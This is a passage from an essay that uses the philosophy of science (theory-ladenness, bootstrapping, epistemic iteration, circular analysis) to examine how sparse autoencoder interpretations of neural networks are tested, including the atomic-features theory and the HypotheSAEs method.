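The network's own directions and the dictionary with the child latent both reconstruct the activations with zero error. A preference for sparsity breaks the tie in favour of the dictionary with the child latent, which is not the one the network uses. The answer to a question about the network's behaviour, such as what happens to the readout when "small" replaces "short", does not depend on such a preference.

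### What a successful intervention supports

Defenders of SAEs can reply that interventions act on the real network and may fail. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge latent at a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the bridge, though it could have continued to answer normally or produced nonsense. People could see this in the output without consulting the encoder. Random networks could not have passed such a test, because they have no coherent behaviour to change. This is a good reply to the worry that the procedure is circular, and it supports the third of the four claims, that changing the latent changes the output.

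The fourth claim needs more. In the example with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, the effect of the child latent was real, and only its explanation was wrong. In general, if the next step reads $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, adding an amount $\alpha$ of some direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes the readout by

$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

All directions with the same component along $\mathbf{p}$ therefore have the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, measuring this effect would determine one component of the direction and leave the other 2,303 free. A model's full output contains far more information than one readout, so real experiments can exclude many of these directions. But a researcher who only checks whether the output is about bridges uses very little of that information.

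Joshi and colleagues make the same point about steering for honesty or refusal. A direction that reliably changes the behaviour is a "control handle", which is often all an application needs. Before claiming that the model has a variable for honesty, they would want to see that the direction also works on other kinds of text, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and ideally combines with other interventions as one would expect of such a variable. The direction could fail these tests even when the original steering succeeds.

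Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. Ablating the parent latent had no effect because it was already inactive. In other cases, the network has a second way of producing the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablated each in turn might conclude that the network uses neither.

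One could instead look for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour. Either $A$ or $B$ alone is enough, and the two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one. A different intervention rules out both. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only $B$ mattered. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only $A$. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts all the results.

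Adding questions in this way can only reduce the number of explanations that match all the answers exactly. But the researcher has to think of the right questions, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the alternatives. With the word "short", removing $\mathbf{p}$ and leaving $\mathbf{c}$ in place separated them. No ablation of the dictionary's latents removes $\mathbf{p}$ alone, because the parent latent is inactive on that word and ablating the child latent removes both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$.

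## Whether a test that presupposes a theory can refute it

Chanin and colleagues exposed the mistake about "short" with a linear probe. The probe works without the dictionary but shares one of its assumptions, that the network stores a word's first letter along a direction. Tests of claims about activations nearly always share some assumption with the claims, because a researcher has to decide what to measure in a list of thousands of numbers. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about whether a test that borrows from a theory can still refute it.

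### How theory enters an observation

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when it, or its description, depends on theory the observer already holds. The term covers several effects that threaten a test in different ways.

Theory can affect what people notice. In 1875 Arthur Worthington lit falling drops of milk with a strobe and drew symmetrical splashes from memory. When he photographed splashes in 1894, they were irregular, and he found that he had drawn some irregular ones years earlier and dismissed them as accidents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), such effects are real, but scientists can often correct them. Brewer and Loschky (2005), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Influences on Observation*, add that theory can also help a scientist observe, if the theory is accurate.

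Observers also use the words of a theory to report what they see. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Pierre Duhem described a physicist who watches a spot of light move along a scale and, when asked what he is doing, says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that Tycho Brahe, who believed the sun moves round the earth, and Kepler, who believed the reverse, would in a sense see different things at dawn.

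Kuhn held a similar view of Priestley and Lavoisier, but their measurements suggest that people with rival theories can still agree on a test's result. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by running it into a tube over water, adding nitric oxide and reading the change in the water level. Priestley thought this measured phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen, but he still reported the same water levels. Feser (2025) points out that, on Hanson's own account, theory-ladenness does not by itself imply relativism.

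Finally, an observer has to trust the instrument, and the reasons for trusting it come from theory. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if mercury expands with heat in the expected way, even if the nurse never thinks about it. Duhem concluded that experiments never test a hypothesis alone. If a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but the failure does not show which.

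Ablating the "starts with S" latent did not change how the network treated "short", and this result was ambiguous in the same way. Trust in the instrument is a particular problem here because researchers test a hypothesis about the latent by reading the latent itself.

### The case that testing only elaborates the discovery

A critic can use this to argue against separating discovery from justification. A researcher takes from a dictionary the hypothesis that a latent represents some property, then picks texts by the latent's activity, intervenes along its direction and describes the result with its label. If the label fits badly, the researcher writes a better one or drops the latent as uninterpretable. According to the critic, no result could count against the assumption that the network works with separate, sparse, additive directions, so these tests only describe the hypothesis in more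 detail and never justify it.

This argument assumes that all tests of a dictionary's hypotheses use the dictionary's terms. Hypotheses about the question marks in DeepMind's dataset can be tested without those terms, but for claims about the inside of a network, often almost all the tests use them. The argument also assumes that a test stated in a theory's terms cannot count against the theory, and the history of physics contains counterexamples to that.

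When Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on oil drops, he assumed that charge comes in equal units and used this assumption to plan his measurements and describe the results. But as the philosopher James Woodward points out, the measurements could still have refuted the assumption. Charges of 3.2, 4.8 and 8.0 (in $10^{-19}$ coulombs) are all multiples of 1.6. If he had kept finding values such as 3.2, 4.1 and 5.3, no unit of plausible size would have fit them.

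Millikan's work also shows how such a test can go wrong. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" next to the data for one drop. After he calculated a charge that disagreed with his other values, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without giving a reason. An experimenter who leaves out every such drop can no longer get a conflicting result. Similarly, if researchers discard every latent whose label scores badly, their test can no longer refute the claim that the latents in a dictionary have clear meanings.

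### Data that could have gone the other way

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour gave a general account of how a theory can help test its own parts, a process he called bootstrapping. In his account, evidence supports a hypothesis if we can use the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the evidence, and if the same calculation could have produced a counterexample from different evidence.

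Suppose the hypothesis is the gas law $PV=kT$, where $P$ is the pressure of a sample of gas, $V$ its volume, $T$ its temperature, and $k$ a constant that nobody can measure directly. One set of readings can't test the hypothesis, because any readings give some value of $k$. For example, $P=100$, $V=3$ and $T=300$ give $k=1$. If someone then compresses the same sample to a volume of 2 at the same temperature, the pressure should be 150. A reading of 180 would give $k=1.2$ and contradict the hypothesis, even though $k$ can be found only by assuming it.

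One of Glymour's examples is the claim that planets farther from the centre take longer to complete their orbits. Copernican astronomers could calculate the distances from the observed positions, so they might have found a distant planet with a short period. Ptolemy's theory left the distances open, so his followers could not use the same observations to test the claim.

A label score is a test in Glymour's sense, because "starts with S" could turn out to be a poor predictor of when the latent is active. The sparse sum is more like the first value of $k$, because an SAE returns such a sum for any activation. Obtaining one is therefore no evidence that the network uses it.

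Glymour's account faced objections as a full theory of evidence. He originally let a hypothesis be tested relative to itself, as in the gas example, and *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* notes that this "macho-bootstrapping" attracted criticism. David Christensen then found cases that met Glymour's definition although the evidence seemed to give no support, and Żytkow (1986) describes how Glymour added a condition to exclude them. In *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, Christensen (1990) argued that this repair fails completely and that any similar one must fail too. These objections count against treating Glymour's condition as sufficient for support, but they give no reason to accept a result as support if no possible result could have counted against the hypothesis.

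A further difficulty is that a theory can restrict the data used to test it. In his formal version of Glymour's account, Bas van Fraassen observes that a theory limits which situations are possible and so has implications for what evidence anyone could obtain. Every reading from a dictionary, for example, is a list of non-negative numbers, mostly zeros, so no reading could indicate that an activation is not a sparse sum. To find that out, a researcher has to look at something else, such as the reconstruction error.

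### Independent theories and unlike instruments

Peter Kosso asks that a test be able to fail and also that it rely on theories independent of the one being tested. In *Observation*, Kosso (1998) argues that all scientific observation may depend on background theories, but not necessarily on the theory under test. If the two are independent, the test is not circular. Galileo needed some optics to trust his telescope, but optics does not assume that the earth moves.

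In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna reported flashes on a screen from elements that, according to Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, produced none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with a set-up in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at almost the same rate in both. Chadwick could therefore conclude, without assuming either side's view of the atom, that their reports were unreliable.

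However, how independent a test is depends on the claim. A probe trained on a list of words doesn't rely on any particular dictionary, so it can show that a latent misses "short", but it still assumes that properties lie along directions. Replacing "short" with "small" and watching the network's output relies on neither a dictionary nor that assumption.

Sometimes no independent theory is available. Physicists use models from general relativity to extract the signals of merging black holes, where gravity is so strong that the theory has had little testing. They then subtract the modelled signal to check whether the remainder looks like noise, and compare estimates from the signal's low-frequency and high-frequency parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either check could reveal a failure of relativity. A similar check for a sparse autoencoder is to remove everything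 its dictionary reconstructs and see what the network does with the remainder.

Ian Hacking argued that agreement between different instruments is evidence that what they show is real. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope shows them in the same places. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if both showed the same bodies when none were there. He also pointed to the tiny lettered grids that microscopists use to find their place. A manufacturer draws the grid at a visible size and shrinks it, and the microscope shows the same letters.

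Hacking's argument applies poorly to two SAEs because both are designed to find sparse sums, so their agreement could come from that shared design. Disagreement between them is still informative. Even different instruments can agree for the wrong reason. For example, a probe and an SAE might both respond to a pattern in the text that the network only passes on. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations are a closer parallel to Hacking's grid because the true directions were known in advance. Most SAE designs missed nearly all of those directions.

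### Thermometers before temperature

Early thermometer makers had nothing to check their instruments against. To show that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they would have needed to know the temperature already. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists escaped this circularity without first finding an assumption they could be certain of.

The people who developed thermometers began with the sensation of hot and cold, which was enough to show that a liquid in a tube usually rises when things get hotter. The tube then proved more consistent than the sensation. Water at one temperature can feel warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, and people accepted the tube's reading over what their hands felt. Once they had reliable boiling and freezing points, they could add a scale.

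In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared different kinds of thermometer. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so if a kind of thermometer is correct, instruments of that kind must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old.

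Regnault's comparison suggests that dictionaries from training runs differing only in their random seed should agree, but many latents fail this test. Interpretability research has also sometimes proceeded by iteration. Spelling tests revealed absorption, and researchers then designed dictionaries to reduce it. First letters are an unusually good fixed point because anyone can check them, but researchers have no such check for a latent that seems to represent honesty. Even dictionaries that agree may be inaccurate, since a whole family of instruments can share an error. Chang accepts that iteration gives progress without guaranteeing truth.

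### Inheriting a vocabulary and inheriting a verdict

These replies suggest a distinction that the critic's argument overlooks. A test can use a theory's terms to choose what to measure and to describe the result without guaranteeing the same conclusion about a claim whatever the network is like. Millikan used his theory's terms in this way. If he had systematically discarded drops that disagreed with the theory, his procedure would also have fixed the conclusion in advance.

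By Bayes's theorem, passing a test raises the odds of a hypothesis only if true hypotheses pass more often than false ones. If the procedure guarantees a pass, true and false hypotheses pass equally often and the odds stay the same. Borrowing a theory's terms does not by itself fix either pass rate, so a test that uses them can still be informative. The two rates can also be close when failure is possible but unlikely, as when random networks get label scores as high as trained ones. Glymour's condition that failure be possible is therefore a minimum, and a good test also needs false hypotheses to fail often.

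The same test can inherit a verdict on one claim and not on another:

| Test | Claim that it could refute | Claim that it could not refute |
|---|---|---|
| Score a label on new texts | The label predicts when the latent is active | The network uses the latent as a unit |
| Steer with a latent and check whether the output fits the label | The direction affects the output as the label predicts | The direction contains only the labelled property |
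| Compare dictionaries from two seeds | Training always finds the same latents | The network's representations are sparse sums |

The critic is right about the claims in the last column, but wrong to conclude that the tests only elaborate the discovery. The vocabulary a test inherits still limits what the test can find. For example, a test that measures one latent at a time will not reveal that a model represents the weekdays in a circle, however fairly the researcher scores it.

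### A test of the ontology

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the paper that recommended SAEs for unknown concepts, set out to test the dictionary's ontology itself in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate about how a model represents a text $x$:

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,\mathbf{a}_1+z_2(x)\,\mathbf{a}_2+\cdots+z_M(x)\,\mathbf{a}_M$$

The $M$ directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ are the atoms. At most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero, and none is negative. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of $2K$ or fewer of them comes close to cancelling out. This makes the strengths recoverable, because if two different lists of strengths gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and the directions weighted by those entries would cancel out completely, contradicting the postulate.

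Their first theorem is that if the texts use every combination of $K$ atoms at sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary of the same size can describe all the texts exactly with $K$ directions each. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ directions for some texts. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from a window and saves a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for tree and sidewalk.

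A real SAE has too few latents for all the atoms and reconstructs only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents, trained with the right $K$ to nearly the lowest possible error, recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\geq C\,T(m)$$

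where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The principle also requires that no atom always brings another with it. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ falls, so the dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. This gives three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents for the atoms that are common in both.
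3. Sufficiently large dictionaries will have latents for both parent and child properties, even if the parents disappear at intermediate sizes.

The third prediction needs its own proof, because a child property always brings its parent with it. Using $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for the parent and child directions as before, the same activation can be written in many ways:

$$z_p\,\mathbf{p}+z_c\,\mathbf{c}=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{p}+z_c\,(\mathbf{c}-\lambda\mathbf{p})$$

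With $\lambda=-1$ and both strengths equal to 1, the parent latent has the value 0 and the child latent writes $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. This is the dictionary that hid the first letter of "short". The proof excludes it by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. A negative $\lambda$ would then sometimes give the parent latent a negative value, which the postulate forbids. If $\lambda$ is zero or more, the parent latent is active whenever the parent property is present, although the child's direction remains uncertain. The assumption about strength may not hold for spelling, since it is hard to see how a word could be strongly "short" but only weakly start with S.

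Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector so that a computer can compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of the directions was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared where latents were active instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

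To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries on five collections of text, including one of datasets built from Wikipedia and one of datasets not built from it. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. They compared this with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Usually none of these matched, and never more than 15% did.

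They tested the third prediction on words grouped by their first letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. At every level of these hierarchies, the best single latents identified the categories most accurately, on average, in one of the two largest dictionaries. The parent latent for the letter "a" disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, it was active on 96% of words that start with "ab". With 2,048 latents, its closest equivalent was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent was active instead. With 131,072 latents, a general latent for "a" was again active on 95%.

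### Whether the predictions could have failed

These tests use latents throughout, but that does not settle in advance whether the predictions hold. Each dictionary was trained separately, and nothing in the procedure forces a latent in a small dictionary to reappear in a larger one. Earlier results on seeds and on splitting gave good reason to expect that it would not. The theory also predicts that the common latents should reappear, and in the larger dictionaries a latent's frequency was a good predictor of whether it did.

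But the first prediction is only "many", and the theory does not give a number. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. For $m=4{,}096$ this is 64 times an unknown constant, so a result far below 70% would also have been compatible with the theory. The paper concedes that the guarantee is weak, and reports that SAEs recover many more atoms in simulations.

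The threshold for a match also admits some mixtures. The latent that writes $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, with both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, so it would just count as a match for either atom. A match is therefore good evidence that two dictionaries learned related directions, but weaker evidence that they learned the same atom.

The larger dictionaries in which parents returned also had more active latents per text, 128 instead of 32. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. This still fits the theory, which requires the right $K$, but it removes the most surprising evidence that size alone brings parents back.

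One supporting analysis does get its result from the theory it presupposes. To show that latents in small dictionaries are mixtures of atoms, the paper uses the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, so the largest dictionary consists of pure atoms by definition. The paper offers this analysis only as an illustration.

Common, recurring topics in the texts themselves might produce the same results, if any reasonable embedding preserves them. Country music would then get a latent in most dictionaries whether or not the model had learned to represent it as a unit. Heap and colleagues showed how a random network can preserve sparse structure in its input, so running the same three tests on an embedding model with random weights would help to show whether the results depend on what the model learned. Principal components are a weak substitute for this control, because they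 have to be perpendicular and change easily with the data. The paper also compares SAEs with k-means clusters, which shrink steadily as their number grows. But each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the average cluster has to shrink, as the paper partly acknowledges.

Curved representations are another possible rival, but the paper argues that they are compatible with atoms, because small groups of latents trace out shapes for dates and colours. If so, finding a curve would not count against the theory, which removes one of the more obvious ways to refute it.

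The results also come from models that do not generate text. An embedding is the final output of a computation and summarises a whole text so that it can be compared with others. In a text-generating model, the activations at a middle layer belong to one token and carry information that later layers will use. A theory of atoms could hold for embeddings but fail for these activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Even if the predictions held there, they would show only that the representations have stable parts, and interventions would still be needed to show that the network computes with them.

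### Whether the framing matters if predictions succeed

If such predictions continue to succeed, including in text-generating models, a realist would take this as evidence that atoms exist in the network, because the success would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Agreement between different models would strengthen the case. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents, or 8%, were active on closely matching sets of texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that models may be learning a shared set of "platonic atoms". However, both dictionaries were trained on the same texts, so the agreement may again reflect the texts.

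Realists also have to say which successes count. In the "short" example, the child latent correctly predicted the effects of ablation and steering but divided the activation in the wrong place.

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is more cautious. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about everything observable. He counted the moons of Jupiter as observable, because astronauts could see them from close up, but not things visible only through a microscope. This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network, where a researcher can read every activation exactly but can't read off whether a particular direction is one of the network's own units. A follower of van Fraassen could use the dictionary to predict activations and outputs without having an opinion about units.

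This position is demanding because it requires the theory to be right about all observable results, including ones that nobody has checked. The claim that the network relies on recognising the word "short" fails this standard, because it predicts that replacing "short" with "small" will make a difference, and the replacement makes none. Inherited framing can therefore still do harm even if we give up belief in real units, since a bad way of dividing an activation will eventually give a wrong prediction.

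Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. On this view, splitting is a failure only if we expect one true decomposition, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is persuasive for "punctuation" and "comma", which can both be useful categories. But absorption is still a failure by those standards, and two dictionaries that differ only by seed do not obviously describe different levels.

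The recent turn to "pragmatic interpretability" goes further. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, its supporters would rather improve results on measurable proxy tasks than use a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a question about what researchers can recover, "not about what entities exist", so they do not demand a realist answer either. But they worry that success on a proxy does not by itself show when the method will work elsewhere, and they think that showing this requires causal assumptions.

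The pragmatic answer suits steering and detecting harmful requests, where researchers can measure whether a method works. It is less suited to discovering unknown concepts, because researchers cannot measure how well a method detects a concept until they have found that concept.

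## Exploring and confirming on separate data

When a researcher searches for a concept among the thousands of latents in a dictionary, some will stand out by luck. Suppose a researcher has 16,384 latents and a collection of texts that readers have marked as persuasive or unpersuasive. The researcher tests each latent for a difference between the two groups, using the usual 5% threshold. If no latent has any real connection with persuasiveness, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so about 819 will pass. Someone who reads the labels of those 819 latents will easily find a few that seem related to persuasiveness.

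Testing those 819 latents again on the same texts would tell us nothing new, because they would all pass again. On new texts, each has only a 5% chance of passing, so about 41 would pass on average. Both averages hold even if the latents are correlated, since the expected number of passes is the sum of the individual chances. If the latents are independent, the number that pass the first test will usually be within about 56 of 819, but if many of them respond to the same words, they will pass or fail together and the number could be much further from 819. The figure of 41 also assumes that the new texts are independent of the old ones. If both sets contain articles by the same few writers, the same chance pattern can appear in both.

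The researcher could instead use a stricter threshold from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000003. The chance of even one false pass is then at most 5%, no matter how the latents are correlated. But real effects are also harder to detect, because a latent's difference now has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the 2 that would be enough for a single test.

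Splitting the texts into two halves can be a better use of the data, but only if the first half produces a short list. Testing 20 latents on the second half requires an effect of about 3.0 standard errors. Standard errors are about 1.4 times as large with half the texts, so this corresponds to about 4.3 on the full data, slightly less than the 4.7 required without splitting. Testing all 819 on the second half would correspond to about 5.7, which is worse than not splitting.

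### Using the same data twice

The Bonferroni correction requires a count of the tests, and a researcher who browses through latents usually doesn't have one. *The meaning of “significance” for different types of research* (De Groot, 2014, translated from a 1956 Dutch paper) describes this problem in psychology. Someone who looks through data and tests whatever seems interesting has made an unknown number of comparisons, so nobody can calculate how often chance would produce an equally good result. De Groot therefore separated exploratory research from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and argued that statistical inference makes sense only in confirmatory research.

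The statistician John Tukey agreed that confirmation needs a hypothesis first, but he thought exploration deserved its own methods. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) explain that he wanted explorers to examine data thoroughly with graphs and numerical summaries, without significance tests. They should record ordinary and negative patterns as well as surprising ones, and use what they learn to plan later experiments. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) are more permissive. They call a test "wonky" if it uses the data that inspired it, but accept such tests if researchers label them exploratory. Feest and Devezer reply that there is no reason to expect an invalid test to be good at finding hypotheses.

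Neuroscientists have the same problem as users of sparse dictionaries, because a brain scan measures around 100,000 small volumes called voxels and researchers analyse only a few of them in detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis selected data and then drew conclusions from the same data in a way that could distort the result. Another 20 papers gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think all 57 papers reached false conclusions, because the distortion may often be small or affect only a side issue.

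Their first demonstration shows that it can also be very large. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis used all the data to find voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. It split the data only after this step, training a classifier on half of the scanning runs and testing it on the rest. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data.

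After Kriegeskorte and colleagues corrected the selection of voxels, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced one false finding and exaggerated the size of a real one. A researcher would make the same mistake by using a whole dataset to choose latents and then training and testing a probe on separate halves of it.

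A strict threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, even when the effect is real. In a second demonstration, a simulated brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. The region was located by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. Voxels at its edge were more likely to be included if noise had raised their activity in A, so the region seemed to respond more to A than to B. This false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

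Dividing data into groups can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes neurons whose average firing rate does not change after some manipulation. If researchers group the neurons by their initial rates, the slow ones seem to have sped up. Noise alone can produce this result, because a neuron that was unusually slow at first partly by chance will tend to be closer to its normal rate the next time.

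### When old data can support a hypothesis

However, separate data are not always necessary. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether data can support a hypothesis built from them, as in Zahar's discussion of special relativity. John Worrall, who developed Zahar's idea, argues that if a theory leaves a quantity open and scientists use a measurement to set its value, the measurement supports that value for anyone who already accepts the theory. It does not support the theory itself, because a different measurement would have led to a different value.

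Similarly, if a latent has a simple description at all, twenty texts that activate it may be good evidence for the label "starts with S" over other labels. But a labeller asked for a description will nearly always supply one, so finding a label that fits those texts is weak evidence that a simple description exists.

Deborah Mayo judges evidence by how likely the procedure was to reveal an error if there was one. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score derives the claim about the average entirely from the scores, yet the scores support it as strongly as any evidence could, and testing another class would be pointless. Picking the best of 16,384 latents fails Mayo's standard because an impressive latent would probably turn up even if none of them mattered.

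The question marks in DeepMind's dataset are like the test scores, because the claim was only about that dataset. Testing a claim that harmless requests in general contain more questions would have required new requests.

### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method around this separation. HypotheSAEs starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how many people clicked on them, and looks for properties of the texts that predict the outcome. It works as follows:

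1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns a dictionary of roughly a thousand latents from these vectors. The outcome plays no part in this step.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. It includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which the method adjusts until the desired number of latents remains, usually 20.
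3. For each remaining latent, GPT-4o compares ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation, and writes a label. It does this three times, and the method keeps the label that best separates another 200 texts.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads texts that the earlier steps did not use and decides whether each label applies. A second regression then tests whether these decisions predict the outcome.

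The last step does not use the latents. If one latent responds to most questions but another has absorbed those about food, the label "asks a question directly to the reader" still applies to all the questions. The test is therefore independent of whatever suggested the hypothesis, as the lean thesis requires.

A simple inequality shows how much a hypothesis can lose on the way from latent to label. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the label applies. The separation score $S$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts where the variable is 1 and texts where it is 0, ignoring the sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

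$$S(\hat{Z})\;\geq\; S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min\left(P(\hat{Z}=0),\,P(Z=0)\right)}$$

Suppose a latent has a separation score of 0.30, and the latent and its label are each absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 90%, the label's score is at least $0.30-0.10/0.95$, or about 0.19. If they are both only 70%, the lower bound is below zero, so the label may be useless even though the latent predicts the outcome well.

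Movva and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and bills in the US Congress. They then applied it to three real questions: which of two headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy got more clicks, how many stars a Yelp restaurant review gave, and whether a congressional speaker was a Republican or a Democrat. They reserved about 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches for the final test. They also made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the test data, because Upworthy had sometimes used the same headline in several experiments.

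"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and labels its units, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 hypotheses.

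| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The regression tests all 20 hypotheses together, so a method that proposes the same idea several times gets less credit. NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training examples because they are much slower, but this was still far more than in their original papers. HypoGeniC predicted the star ratings slightly better overall, but some of the hypotheses it used, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating.

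A hypothesis can pass a test on new data and still add nothing to what researchers already know. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a new hypothesis gets credit for something already known. Movva and colleagues checked for this by controlling for earlier findings. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 remained significant after controls for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines added something beyond the five from an earlier study that had used a language model.

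These are good results for SAEs as a source of hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches, but they don't show whether the embedding model itself uses any of the latents.

### What a held-out test still leaves open

*Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for economists, states the general principle behind such tests. If a "firewall" separates the test data from the search for hypotheses, it does not matter how the search worked. This principle is close to the lean thesis, and it applies equally to a person's hunch, an SAE or a language model. However, a language model may have seen the test data during its own training, which would breach the firewall.

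The number of hypotheses still matters when they are tested on separate data. Dell and Rambachan mention one system that proposed 3,296 hypotheses, of which only 13 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. They also warn that the hypothesis that performs best on the test data will usually look better than it is. For example, if 20 hypotheses have no real effect and their errors are independent, the most positive result will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors above zero. A researcher who reports the best result as the true effect repeats the mistake of selecting a hypothesis and estimating its effect on the same data.

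They also applied HypotheSAEs to a survey in which households explained why they expected a certain rate of inflation. The original researchers had coded 2,951 answers by hand, using 479 categories. Dell and Rambachan held out 589 of the answers and measured how much of the variation in expected inflation each set of variables could explain:

| Variables | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
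| Background information about the household | 10.8% |
| Background and 20 labels | 14.7% |
| Background and the 20 latents behind them | 16.7% |
| Background and 479 hand-coded categories | 18.4% |

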